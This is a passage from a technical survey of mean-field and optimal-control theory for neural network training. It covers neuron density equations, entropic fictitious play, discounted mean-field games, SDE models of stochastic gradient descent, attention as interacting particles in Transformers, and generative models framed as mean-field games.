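Mei and colleagues tested the equation on artificial data simple enough for explicit calculation. In one task the network had to distinguish two normal distributions with the same mean but different standard deviations, (1 + Δ) and (1 − Δ) in every direction. Because each distribution is the same in every direction, the density of the neurons depends only on the length of their weight vectors, and the equation reduces to one dimension. With 40 input dimensions, 800 neurons, Δ = 0.8 and a step size of 10⁻⁶, the histograms of weight lengths from stochastic gradient descent closely matched the numerical solution of the equation at several stages of training. The error bound is much weaker than the observed agreement, since it comes to about 0.28 for these settings even without its factor Ce^{CS} and with z = 0.

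In a second task, only 60 of 320 input dimensions carried information. The network had 800 ReLU neurons, a type the theorem does not cover. Its error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, which the density equation reproduced.

A third test used an activation function that falls before it rises. Two runs differed only in the spread of their starting weights (0.1 and 0.4 in the paper's units). One reached a low error and the other stopped at a high one, and the density equation predicted both outcomes.

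This failure can occur even though the loss of a network with one hidden layer, unlike that of a deep one, is convex in ν. Convexity concerns mixtures of distributions, and mixing can remove mass from one place and add it in another, whereas gradient descent must move every neuron along a continuous path. Suppose that each neuron computes c·tanh(wx) and that all of them start at c = w = 0. The gradient is then zero for every neuron, so training never begins, even if a few neurons at c = w = 1 would lower the loss. In general, the flow is stationary whenever ∇Ψ = 0 at every occupied point. A global minimum also requires the occupied points to have the lowest value of Ψ among all possible weights.

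Chizat and Bach, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018), showed for certain types of neuron that if the flow starts from a well-spread distribution and converges, its limit is a global minimiser. Their theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

Another remedy is to add independent noise to every neuron, along with a weight penalty. The noise adds a term ε Δ_a ν_s to the equation, and Mei and colleagues prove that the density then converges to the unique minimiser of the loss plus an entropy penalty. The time this takes does not depend on n, but their proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with D. Because the error bound contains the factor e^{CS}, training for that long could require an enormous number of neurons.

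For noisy training, later work removed the error bound's exponential growth with training time. In *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) study noisy gradient descent with momentum, in which each neuron has a velocity as well as a position. For a convex loss with an entropy penalty, they prove that n neurons approach the mean-field minimum at a rate that does not depend on n, until they are within an error of order 1/n.

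They also tested this on 10,000 images of the handwritten digits 4 and 6 from MNIST, using logistic neurons and ten runs for each width. The text gives the widths as 32 to 1,024 neurons, but the list of settings gives them as 128 to 2,048. The loss fell at almost the same rate for all widths, then levelled off. The level, which includes the kinetic energy of the neurons, fitted the curve C′ + C/n well. The task is easy and the network has only one hidden layer, but the data are real and the error shrinks with width as the theorem predicts.

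### Why there is no backward equation

The density equation is a Fokker-Planck equation in training time, but it is not coupled to an HJB equation. In gradient descent, the velocity −∇Ψ(a; ν_s) depends only on the neurons' current positions, whereas the velocity −∇u in mean-field control depends on future costs. The initial distribution therefore determines the rest of the evolution, and there is no terminal condition.

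The backward pass of backpropagation does not fill this gap, because it runs through the layers and not through training time.

Let the input x be one number with 𝔼x² = 1, let each neuron compute ax, and let the target be 2x. The output depends only on the mean weight m, and the loss is ½(m − 2)². Under gradient descent, every neuron moves at velocity 2 − m, so the error m − 2 shrinks like e^{−s}. This velocity depends only on the current error. If each neuron were instead a player that anticipated the others' movement, it would account for their future reduction of the error and move more slowly. Theorists have reintroduced a game in several ways, each with different players.

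### Neurons that respond to one another

One approach treats the end of training as an equilibrium and ignores the route. Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Entropic Fictitious Play for Mean Field Optimization Problem*, start from the loss of a network with one hidden layer plus the penalty ε KL(ν | γ), the same relative entropy as in the previous section. Imagine that each neuron is a player who takes the population ν as given and chooses a distribution μ from which to draw its weights. It pays ∫ Ψ(a; ν) dμ(a) + ε KL(μ | γ). Its best response is the Gibbs distribution

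Φ(ν)(a) = γ(a) exp( −Ψ(a; ν)/ε ) / Z,

where Z makes the total mass 1. A population is in Nash equilibrium if it is its own best response, ν = Φ(ν). This is also the condition for a minimum of the penalised loss. Since the loss is convex in ν and the entropy is strictly convex, there is exactly one such distribution. In the language of game theory this is a potential game, and the penalised training loss is its potential.

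Noisy gradient descent ends at this equilibrium as well, so the game adds nothing to the description of where training stops. It does suggest another way to get there. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly gives the best response to the past frequencies of the opponents' moves. The method can fail to converge in general games but does converge in potential games. The version for neurons is

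dν_s/ds = α [ Φ(ν_s) − ν_s ],

with a constant α > 0. In the density equation neurons move through weight space. Here they disappear at the rate α, and new ones appear at places drawn from the best response. A population that is stuck in a poor region can therefore escape without crossing the space in between. Chen and colleagues prove that the penalised loss exceeds its minimum by at most ε KL(ν_0 | Φ(ν_0)) e^{−αs}.

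This rate can be made as fast as one likes by increasing α, but it leaves out the computation needed for sampling. The theorem assumes exact sampling from Φ(ν_s) at every moment. In practice, an inner loop of noisy gradient descent produces the samples while the population ν_s, which determines the slopes, stays frozen.

The experiment in the paper fits one period of a sine wave from 101 points, using a network of 1,000 neurons with a ReLU capped at 5, and ε = 0.0005. Each of the 600 outer steps replaces 200 randomly chosen neurons. The inner loop takes 1,000 noisy steps the first time and 50 each time after that, because it restarts from its previous result, for a total of about 31,000 steps. The run took 63 seconds on a laptop, and the final error on 1,000 evenly spaced points was on the order of 10⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining error to the entropy penalty.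 They call the problem a toy example and give no comparison with ordinary gradient descent, so the result shows that the method works but not that it is competitive.

### Whole networks as players

*Game on Random Environment, Mean-Field Langevin System and Neural Networks* (Conforti, Kazeykina and Ren, 2020) studies games with a finite number of players, in which a player can be an entire network. Each player chooses a probability distribution to minimize a cost plus an entropy penalty. The players also observe a common variable, the environment, and may choose a different distribution for each of its values. They cannot change how often each value occurs, just as a firm can set its prices according to the weather but cannot control how often it rains.

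Depth can serve as the environment variable, uniformly distributed between 0 and T. The distribution chosen at the value t is then the distribution of neurons ν_t in the layer at depth t, and a strategy is a complete relaxed control. With a single player, the game is the entropy-penalised training problem for a Mean ODE, with the Gibbs formula and the Fokker-Planck equations of the previous section. The environment is treated as random only to give every depth the same weight.

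In the general theory, a Nash equilibrium exists under continuity and growth conditions, and every equilibrium is a stationary state of the noisy gradient dynamics. If the costs satisfy a monotonicity condition, the equilibrium is unique. If the slopes depend only weakly on the players' distributions, the dynamics converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. For a single player, however, monotonicity is the same as convexity of the cost, which deep networks generally lack. So only the weak-dependence result is likely to help with deep networks, and its condition resembles the strong regularisation conditions in the previous section.

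The game formulation matters more when there really are several players. Conforti and colleagues apply their theory to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

### Players who discount the future

Zhang and Katsoulakis (2023), in *A Mean-Field Games Laboratory for Generative Modeling*, connect the route of gradient descent, and not only its end, with a mean-field game. Their paper is mainly about generative models, but the theorem concerns Wasserstein gradient flows in general. Let F(ν) be a cost such as the training loss, and let Ψ be its derivative. For a constant τ > 0, the population chooses velocities v that minimise

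e^{−S/τ} F(ν_S) + ∫_0^S e^{−s/τ} [ (1/τ) F(ν_s) + ½ ∫ |v_s(a)|² dν_s(a) ] ds,

where the density obeys the continuity equation with velocity v. An individual player pays e^{−s/τ} [ ½|v|² + Ψ(a; ν_s)/τ ] at each moment and e^{−S/τ} Ψ(a; ν_S) at the end. The factor e^{−s/τ} discounts the future, so that costs much later than τ hardly count. The factor 1/τ keeps the cost of position from becoming negligible as τ shrinks.

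Let u be the value function, multiplied by e^{s/τ} to remove the discount. The optimality conditions are

−τ ∂u/∂s + u + (τ/2)|∇u|² = Ψ(a; ν_s),  u(S, a) = Ψ(a; ν_S),

∂ν_s/∂s − div_a( ν_s ∇u ) = 0,

with optimal velocity v = −∇u. This is a genuine coupled system with a backward HJB equation. As τ goes to zero, the terms with τ disappear from the first equation, leaving u = Ψ. The second equation then becomes the gradient flow. The choice of final cost matters here. With a different one, u would have to change abruptly just before S.

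Following one player along its path makes the role of τ clearer. Differentiating the HJB equation with respect to a and solving along the path gives

−v_s = (1/τ) ∫_s^S e^{−(r−s)/τ} ∇Ψ(a_r; ν_r) dr + e^{−(S−s)/τ} ∇Ψ(a_S; ν_S).

The player's velocity is minus a weighted average of the gradients along its path from now on, with weights that decay over a time of about τ. Gradient descent is the case in which only the current gradient has any weight.

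In the example with target 2x and a long horizon, the error shrinks like e^{−λs} with λ = (√(1 + 4τ) − 1)/(2τ). This gives λ = 0.62 for τ = 1, 0.92 for τ = 0.1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.01, while gradient descent has λ = 1. The players with foresight move more slowly because the slopes ahead of them are smaller. When τ is very large, the problem becomes one of reaching a low final cost while moving the population as little as possible.

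Zhang and Katsoulakis assume that F is geodesically convex, meaning convex along optimal-transport paths. This differs from the convexity under mixing that holds for a network with one hidden layer. If all neurons have the same weights a, geodesic convexity requires the loss to be convex as a function of a. The linear neurons of the example satisfy the condition, but neurons with a nonlinear activation generally do not. For ordinary networks, the theorem is therefore a guide to what should happen when τ is small, not a proof. Even where the theorem applies, gradient descent appears only in the limit where the players have no foresight, so the HJB equation adds no information to the density equation.

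### A Hamilton-Jacobi equation that smooths the loss

Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*, used a Hamilton-Jacobi equation for a different purpose, namely to change the loss that gradient descent works on. Their state is the complete weight vector θ of a network, of any depth, so the population is an imagined collection of training runs. Starting from the training loss J, they let it evolve in an artificial smoothing time r:

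∂u/∂r = −½|∇u|² + (1/(2β)) Δu,  u(θ, 0) = J(θ),

where 1/β sets the strength of the noise. The term with Δu is the viscosity. The equation has an explicit solution,

u(θ, r) = −(1/β) log 𝔼 exp( −β J(θ + √(r/β) ξ) ),

with ξ a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This function, called local entropy, is low where there are many good weights nearby.

Smoothing flattens sharp valleys more than wide ones. If J(θ) = ½c|θ|², the smoothed function has curvature c/(1 + cr). For r = 1, a curvature of 100 falls to 0.99, while a curvature of 1 falls only to 0.5.

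Nobody can solve such an equation on a grid when the network has millions of weights, but gradient descent needs only ∇u at the current point. This gradient equals (θ − ⟨θ′⟩)/r, where ⟨θ′⟩ is the average over nearby weights θ′ with density proportional to exp(−βJ(θ′) − β|θ′ − θ|²/(2r)). A fast inner loop of noisy gradient descent, with a force pulling it back to θ, samples from this density, and a slow outer loop moves θ towards the samples' average. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the outer loop becomes gradient descent on u when the inner loop is infinitely fast. They also prove that Elastic-SGD, an existing method in which several computers train copies of a network tied to a common average, is equivalent to gradient descent on u.

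The control interpretation adds a steering term α to the noisy dynamics:

dθ = −∇J(θ) ds − α ds + β^{−1/2} dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding fresh random noise at every step. The aim is to minimise a final cost plus ½∫|α|² ds. The best steering is the gradient of a value function, which solves an HJB equation. Chaudhari and colleagues deduce that the steered process has a lower expected final cost than ordinary noisy gradient descent, by at least the average price of the steering. The reason is simple: α = 0 is one of the allowed choices, so the optimal choice cannot be worse. Nor does the result apply directly to the practical algorithm, which uses the smoothed loss in place of this value function.

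The value function u and the density of the training runs form a forward-backward pair like that of a mean-field game, except that the density depends on u but does not enter the equation for u. For training on several computers, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest costs that depend on the density of the copies, which would give a true mean-field game, but they leave this for later work.

They illustrate the method on a one-dimensional loss with several valleys, where they could solve the equations numerically. Under stochastic gradient descent, the density of the runs stayed in a local minimum. With viscous smoothing it ended near the global minimum, and with non-viscous smoothing it ended in a nearly optimal local minimum. On classification tasks with deep networks, they report shorter training times and lower error on new data. They also report much better performance than with the more common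 way to smooth the loss, which is to average it over normally distributed perturbations.

### Is stochastic gradient descent a diffusion?

Several of these models add noise to gradient descent and take it as a stand-in for the randomness of small batches. The usual continuous model of stochastic gradient descent is a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dθ = −∇J(θ) ds + ( η Σ(θ) )^{1/2} dW,

in which one training step takes a time η and Σ(θ) is the covariance of the batch gradient. Unlike the noise in the entropy models, this noise has a strength that depends on η and on the current weights.

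Li, Tai and E proved in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) that such an SDE approximates stochastic gradient descent in the weak sense, meaning that averages of smooth functions of the weights agree up to an error that shrinks with η. Li, Malladi and Arora point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021) that the proof requires an unrealistically small step size. The criterion is also fairly easy to satisfy. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that for small η the equation without noise is already a valid model. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the SDE describes training at practical step sizes.

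Simulating the SDE directly would require computing the full gradient and the noise covariance at many closely spaced times. Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent batches at each step and combining their losses with the weights (1 + √(2ℓ − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2ℓ − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, so the combined gradient has the same mean, but its covariance is ℓ times as large. They then divide the step size by ℓ and take ℓ times as many steps. For ℓ = 1 this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and as ℓ grows it converges to the SDE. If the results hardly change with ℓ, the SDE is a good model for that training run.

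On image-classification tasks with standard settings, test accuracy stayed the same as ℓ grew. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy was about 89% both with the original batch noise and with normally distributed noise of the same covariance. This is good evidence that the SDE captures the outcome of these runs, although it concerns accuracy and a few summary quantities, not the full distribution of the weights.

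The approximation fails when the step size is large relative to the noise. Li and colleagues explain this for networks with normalisation layers, whose output stays the same when all their weights are scaled up by the same factor. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so every step makes the vector longer. On average, the squared length grows by η²(|∇J|² + Tr Σ) in one step of stochastic gradient descent, where Tr Σ is the total variance of the gradient. Over the same time in the SDE, it grows by only η² Tr Σ, because smooth motion perpendicular to the vector adds no length. The two growth rates can agree only if |∇J|² is small compared with Tr Σ. Larger batches reduce Tr Σ, so the approximation fails when the batch is large enough.

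The same limit applies to a rule that engineers use to train on many processors, which is to multiply the step size by κ when the batch size grows by a factor of κ. The SDE predicts this rule because the rule keeps the noise term constant, and Li and colleagues can estimate from a single small-batch run where it will stop working. The rule can also hold when the SDE fails, so its success does not prove that the SDE is accurate.

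Later experiments applied the same test to other algorithms. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives SDEs for Adam and RMSprop, which adapt the step size of each weight. For Adam on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer residual network, runs with ℓ up to 8 stayed close to the ordinary run in gradient size and variance. These SDEs imply a different scaling rule, which multiplies the step size by √κ. This rule preserved test accuracy in experiments on images and language.

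*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) compares training with and without momentum for a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with batches of 512 and a step size of 0.2, and then increases ℓ. The paper concludes that momentum helps mostly by reducing the instability that large steps cause where the loss curves sharply. The SDE leaves out this instability, and where the SDE is accurate, momentum makes little difference.

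Researchers also disagree about the shape of the noise. An SDE driven by Brownian motion assumes that the noise is close to normal, with finite variance. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that batch gradients have heavy tails and fit a stable Lévy distribution better, which would mean occasional very large jumps. Li and colleagues showed that the 2019 paper's measurement method can classify normal noise as non-normal, and *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* finds finite variance and noise close to normal. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses experiments on several data sets and models to reach the opposite conclusion, and finds that the noise differs from one weight to another.

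The dispute may matter less for accuracy than for theory, since normal noise gave the same 89%. Heavy tails in the weights also do not require heavy tails in the gradient. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024) prove in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for linear regression, an SDE with Brownian noise can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of weights, depending on the step size. The noise in their model grows with the distance from the solution, so a run already far from it receives larger random pushes.

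## Transformers as controlled populations of tokens

A Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, divides a text into tokens, represents each token by a list of numbers, and uses all the lists to update each one. The velocity of a token therefore depends directly on the distribution of the tokens around it, as in a McKean-Vlasov system. In an ordinary residual network, by contrast, one input affects the path of another only through the shared weights.

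### Attention as interaction

The operation that mixes the tokens is attention. Suppose that a text has J tokens x_1, …, x_J, each a list of d numbers. A layer has three weight matrices Q, K and V, and computes from every token a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. Token i then moves according to

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij V x_j,  α_ij = exp(β Qx_i · Kx_j) / Σ_k exp(β Qx_i · Kx_k),

where β is a fixed positive number. The shares α_ij are positive and add up to 1 for each i, so the velocity is a weighted average of the values. The largest shares belong to the tokens whose keys best match the query of token i.

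A small case shows the difference from the earlier models. Let each token be a single number, with Q = 0 and V = 1. The shares are then all equal, so every token's velocity is the average of all the tokens. With these same weights, a token at 1 moves right at speed 2 in a text where the only other token is at 3, and left at speed 1 in a text where the other token is at −3.

In the backward pass of this example, the adjoint of token i obeys dp_i/dt = −(1/J) Σ_j p_j, so it also depends on the adjoints of all the tokens. This sum is the planner's extra term, as with batch normalisation.

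Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as interacting particles. Let μ_t be the distribution with mass 1/J at each token. The sums over tokens become integrals,

dx/dt = ∫ e^{β Qx·Ky} V y dμ_t(y) / ∫ e^{β Qx·Ky} dμ_t(y),

and μ_t obeys the continuity equation with this velocity. Their model also keeps every token on a sphere of radius 1, which stands for layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's list of numbers. It leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, which acts on every token separately, and it has one attention head (one set of Q, K and V) where real layers have several.

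The continuity equation holds exactly for any finite number of tokens, but replacing the tokens with a smooth density is harder to justify. The classical argument that Geshkovski and colleagues cite bounds the Wasserstein distance between the tokens and the density by e^{Ct} times its initial value. For J randomly drawn tokens in d dimensions, that initial value shrinks like J^{−1/(d−1)}. With 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions this factor is about 0.998, so the bound gives almost no assurance that a real text is close to the limit. They note that some other distances give rates that don't depend on dimension in this way in some cases.

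When Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, attention pulls the tokens together. Geshkovski and colleagues show that the quantity

(1/2β) ∬ exp(β x·y) dμ(x) dμ(y)

rises along the flow and is largest when all tokens sit at one point. Changing the sign of V makes the tokens repel one another instead. In simulations the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. To see whether trained networks do something similar, the paper takes ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model, and feeds it a paragraph from Wikipedia. More and more pairs of tokens point in nearly the same direction towards the 24th and last layer, and the effect is stronger if the model runs for 48 layers. This is only one paragraph, and ALBERT is an unusual Transformer because it applies the same weights in every layer, which makes it a good match for a theory with constant weights.

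This model involves no optimisation, since the weights are given in advance. Training optimises them, and each layer must use the same weights for the tokens of every text in the training set.

### Dynamic programming over texts

Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Transformer Training*, turn that choice into a control problem. They keep the layers discrete and include the feed-forward part. For layer l, the weights θ_l consist of Q, K and V together with W, A and b, and the update is

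s_i ← P( s_i + W σ(A x_i + b) + Σ_j α_ij V x_j ).

The function P keeps the result in a bounded region, as normalisation would. The activation σ must be Lipschitz with constant 1, which allows ReLU, and the weights must lie in a closed and bounded set. The argument uses no derivative of the loss.

Here s_i is the part of the token that the layers change, and x_i = (p_i, s_i) also contains a positional encoding p_i, a fixed vector marking the token's place in the text. A distribution has no order, so without p_i, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same three point masses. The layers never change p_i, so the order is preserved from input to output.

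The cost must also respect the order of the tokens. Akman and colleagues compare the final distribution of a text with a target distribution, using a Wasserstein distance in which moving mass from (p, s) to (p′, s′) costs |s − s′|² + λ|p − p′|². If λ is small, the optimal plan might match the first output with the third target. Let δ be the smallest distance between two position encodings and D the diameter of the region that contains the s_i. If λ > D²/δ², the optimal plan pairs every output with its own target, because a mismatch in position adds more to the cost than it could save in |s − s′|². The cost is then the ordinary average squared error.

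With N training texts, the state of the problem is the list of their token distributions, μ^1, …, μ^N. Write Φ(μ, θ) for the distribution that a layer with weights θ produces from μ, and ν^k for the target of text k. The lowest remaining cost satisfies

C_L(μ^1, …, μ^N) = (1/N) Σ_k W_λ(μ^k, ν^k)²,

C_l(μ^1, …, μ^N) = min_θ C_{l+1}( Φ(μ^1, θ), …, Φ(μ^N, θ) ),

where W_λ is the Wasserstein distance just described. This is a discrete-layer relative of the HJB equation on distributions, with one change. Each text is now a population of its own, so the data set as a whole is a distribution over distributions. Because the layers are continuous and the weights lie in a closed and bounded set, the minimum exists at every layer. The resulting weights are globally optimal, not merely stationary as in Pontryagin's principle.

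Dynamic programming produces a feedback policy, which gives the best weights for any list of distributions that might arrive at layer l. A Transformer needs weights that stay fixed after training. Because the layers add no randomness and the training texts are known, one can run the policy once on the training set and keep the weights it selects at each layer, which do as well on that set as the policy itself. The policy responds to the training distribution as a whole, not to individual texts that users enter later. If the layers added random noise, the later distributions would be unpredictable, and fixed weights could do worse than the policy.

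Akman and colleagues also prove that the method is consistent. If the training sets converge to the true distribution, the loss on that distribution of the weights optimal for each training set converges to the lowest possible loss. Unlike the sampling theorem of E and colleagues, this result does not require the solution to be isolated or stable, so it also covers networks with flat sets of equally good weights. But it gives no rate of convergence, and it applies only to weights that are globally optimal for the training set.

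### Three grids and their cost

The recursion involves infinitely many states and weights. To compute with it, Akman and colleagues round three things:

- each token moves to the nearest point of a finite grid, at most 1/r away;
- each distribution on that grid is replaced by the closest one whose masses are multiples of 1/ℓ;
- the weights of a layer come from a finite set that has a member within 1/m of every allowed choice.

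Their theorem states that the optimal weights of the rounded problem, when used in the original network, give a cost at most e(r, ℓ, m) above the minimum, and that e tends to zero as the grids become finer. The proof requires ℓ to grow like r^{d+1}. The error from rounding the tokens is at most a constant times (1/r)(1 + Λ + … + Λ^L), where Λ is a Lipschitz constant of a layer. When Λ exceeds 1, the grid has to become exponentially finer as layers are added to keep this bound from growing.

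The small numerical example uses a two-layer network with 35 training and 15 test sequences, all synthetic and four tokens long. The target is an attention operation in which output i is an average of the inputs x_j, weighted in proportion to exp(0.3 x_i · x_j). With r = 10 and ℓ = 20 fixed, the training and test losses both fall as the set of candidate weights grows. The second rounding has no effect in this setting, because four tokens give masses that are multiples of 1/4 and therefore of 1/20. In a separate run with 25 sequences and m = 10, the cost of the rounded model approaches the true cost as the other two grids are refined. Akman and colleagues limited the number of parameters and the rank of the weight matrices to make the computation possible.

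The reason is the number of possible states. Suppose each token were a single number between −1 and 1. Ten grid points would be enough to put every value within 0.1 of a grid point, and four positions would make 40 points in all. There are about 2.8 × 10^15 ways to spread 20 units of mass over 40 points. A state of the recursion consists of 35 such distributions, so there are more than 10^540 states at every layer.

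Most of these states can never occur, and the code skips those. If a layer has M candidate weight settings, at most M^l states are reachable after l layers. There are also M^l ways to choose the weights of l layers, so the recursion saves work only when different choices lead to the same rounded state. M grows exponentially with the number of weights. For example, a layer with tokens of two numbers, a positional encoding of four numbers, one feed-forward neuron, and queries and keys of one number each has 33 weights. Even if every weight could take only two values, there would be 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, settings per layer and about 7 × 10^19 for two layers. By contrast, the work for one step of gradient descent grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

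Akman and colleagues say that their procedure is not a competitor to gradient descent and does not scale. They value it for showing that optimal weights exist and what they are. They did not train a Transformer by gradient descent, even on the toy task, so the example does not show how far ordinary training falls short of the optimum.

Their model also lacks the causal mask, which in language models stops each token from using the tokens after it. They point out that a mask jumps between 0 and 1, which breaks the continuity the proofs rely on. This may be a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the positions form a finite set, so a jump between two of them is not a discontinuity as long as every position keeps its share 1/J of the mass.

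### Whole sequences as the state

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, describe the same kind of network with a different population. A member is now an entire sequence X, a table with one row for each of its J tokens. The layers compute

X_{l+1} = X_l + ε F(X_l, θ_l),

where F combines causally masked attention with a feed-forward part, and ε is the thickness of a layer (not the strength of an entropy penalty, as in earlier sections). The paper allows an additional factor that varies with depth, omitted here. As ε shrinks with the total depth T = Lε fixed, the sequences follow dX/dt = F(X, θ_t), and their distribution obeys the continuity equation.

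Tokens still interact, but now inside F. The velocity of one sequence does not depend on any other sequence. Mathematically, this is the model of E and colleagues with a larger state, and "mean-field" again has the weaker sense. The advantage is that the earlier theory applies almost unchanged, whereas Akman and colleagues need distributions of tokens to describe each text.

The terminal cost is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. At each position the network assigns a score z_j to every word j in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities π_j = exp(z_j)/Σ_k exp(z_k), and the loss is −log π of the word that actually comes next, averaged over positions. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is (π − y)/J, where y is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. This softmax residual, passed back through the map H from final states to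 scores, is the terminal value of the adjoint:

P_T = DH(X_T)ᵀ (π − y)/J.

Huan and Yuan use the sign convention of backpropagation, so an optimal control minimises their averaged Hamiltonian. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the network gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first word is correct, the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) divided by J, and gradient descent raises the first word's score and lowers the other two.

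The softmax residual, unlike the terminal adjoint of a squared loss, never vanishes, even for a network that fits all its data, because the softmax gives every word a positive probability. As a result, a network that already predicts every word correctly can often reduce its loss further by enlarging its scores, so there may be no best weights. Huan and Yuan keep the scores from growing without limit by restricting the weights to a bounded set. To guarantee that an optimal weight curve exists, they need a further restriction, such as a limit on how fast the weights may change with depth.

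### What the error bound covers

Their main estimate compares the loss of a real network on N training sequences, J_{N,ε}(θ), with the loss of the continuous model on the whole population, J(θ). For weights fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_{N,ε}(θ) − J(θ)| ≤ C ε + B √( log(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where B is an upper limit on the loss of one sequence. The error is therefore of order ε + √(log(1/δ)/N). The first term comes from the finite thickness of the layers. Each layer departs from the continuous path by an amount of order ε², there are T/ε layers, and the errors can grow on the way, so C contains an exponential in T times the Lipschitz constant of F. The second term is the usual error of an average over N independent samples. For B = 10, a million sequences and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.016.

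Training picks weights because they do well on the training sequences, so the bound, which assumes weights fixed in advance, no longer applies. Huan and Yuan also derive bounds that hold for all weights in a class at once. If each layer has q possible settings, the class contains q^{T/ε} networks and the sampling term becomes of order √(T log q/(Nε)), which grows as the layers become thinner. For continuous weights the corresponding term is roughly √(P/N), up to a logarithm, where P is the total number of weights. It is small only if the training sequences greatly outnumber the weights, a condition that the theorem of E and colleagues avoids. The best balance between thin layers and few weights gives an error of order N^{−1/3}, so halving the error takes about eight times as many sequences. Huan and Yuan state that these estimates are not a full generalisation theory for Transformers trained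 by stochastic gradient descent.

If training starts and stays in a region where a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds, stochastic gradient descent reduces the excess loss geometrically down to a level set by the noise. One can verify this inequality when only the output map is trainable, its scores stay bounded and its features are sufficiently varied. For a complete Transformer it remains an assumption, partly because of flat directions. For example, if two weights a and b affect the output only through their product, increasing one and reducing the other can leave the network unchanged.

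Starting in the right region is a separate problem. Huan and Yuan build two versions of a tiny Transformer with a single training input and one trainable number a. The two losses are approximately

c(a² − 1)² + τa  and  c(a² − 1)² − τa,

plus a constant, with τ much smaller than c. The lowest point is near a = −1 in one version and near a = +1 in the other. A rule that chooses the starting weights from the input data alone gives the same start in both cases, so it cannot guarantee fast convergence to the best solution in both. They suggest solving a coarse version of the continuous control problem first and using its weights as the starting point, but they have not tried it. The paper contains no experiments.

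For the main calculations, they use one attention head, a smooth activation and no layer normalisation, and assume that the states stay bounded. They argue that several heads or a smooth form of normalisation would change only the constants.

With very many heads, a layer becomes a distribution over the heads' weights, as in the Mean ODE. Combining this with the token picture gives a model in which the distribution of tokens changes from layer to layer and the distribution of weights changes during training. According to *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026), Barboni, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré derived this joint limit for deep Transformers and used the neural tangent kernel to prove local convergence. The 2026 paper gives conditions under which the joint equations have solutions and identifies where convexity gives global convergence.

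## Generative models as mean-field games

Many generative models produce new data, such as images, by moving points. Each sample starts as a list of random numbers and follows a differential equation for a time T, after which it should look like data. A neural network gives the sample's velocity v(t, x) at each time t and position x.

The coupled equations describe generative models more directly than they describe classifiers. One layer of a classifier can only produce velocity fields of the form f(·, θ_t). In a generative model, a whole network computes the field, and a large network can closely approximate any smooth function of x and t, so it is reasonable to optimise over all velocity fields, as the HJB equation does. A classifier's loss also scores each image separately, so the equation for u does not depend on m. A generative model's objective has to compare the density of all the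 samples with the density of the data, because a model that produced the same excellent photograph every time would be useless. This comparison can bring m into the equation for u.

### One objective with three costs

Zhang and Katsoulakis, whose discounted game appeared earlier, write a whole family of generative models as one problem. It is to choose v so as to minimise

𝓜(m_T) + ∫_0^T 𝓘(m_t) dt + ∫_0^T ∫ L(x, v(t, x)) m(t, x) dx dt,

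where m obeys the Fokker-Planck equation with velocity v and noise of strength σ. The terminal cost 𝓜 measures how far the final density is from the desired one. The interaction cost 𝓘 depends on the density along the way, and the action cost L is a price for movement. The Lagrange-multiplier argument used earlier for a residual network gives the backward equation

−∂u/∂t + H(x, ∇u) − (σ²/2) Δu = δ𝓘/δm,  u(T, x) = δ𝓜/δm,

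with H(x, p) = max_v [−p·v − L(x, v)]. Here δ/δm is the derivative with respect to the population. The best velocity is the v that attains the maximum at p = ∇u.

One training procedure minimises this single objective, so training is a mean-field control problem. It is a game only in the sense of the potential games described earlier. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* that when 𝓘 and 𝓜 are convex under mixing, every equilibrium of such a game also minimises the objective.

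### Flows that end in the same place

A continuous normalising flow carries the data to a standard normal distribution, whose density is γ. To generate new data, one draws normal random numbers and runs the flow backward. The method is popular because one can compute the density exactly. Along the path of a sample,

d/dt log m(t, x(t)) = −div v(t, x(t)).

The plain version has 𝓜 = KL(m_T | γ) and no other cost, which amounts to maximising the likelihood of the training data. The final condition becomes u(T, x) = 1 + log(m(T, x)/γ(x)), so a sample's final cost is higher where the samples are denser than the normal distribution. Because u now depends on the density, the two equations can no longer be solved separately.

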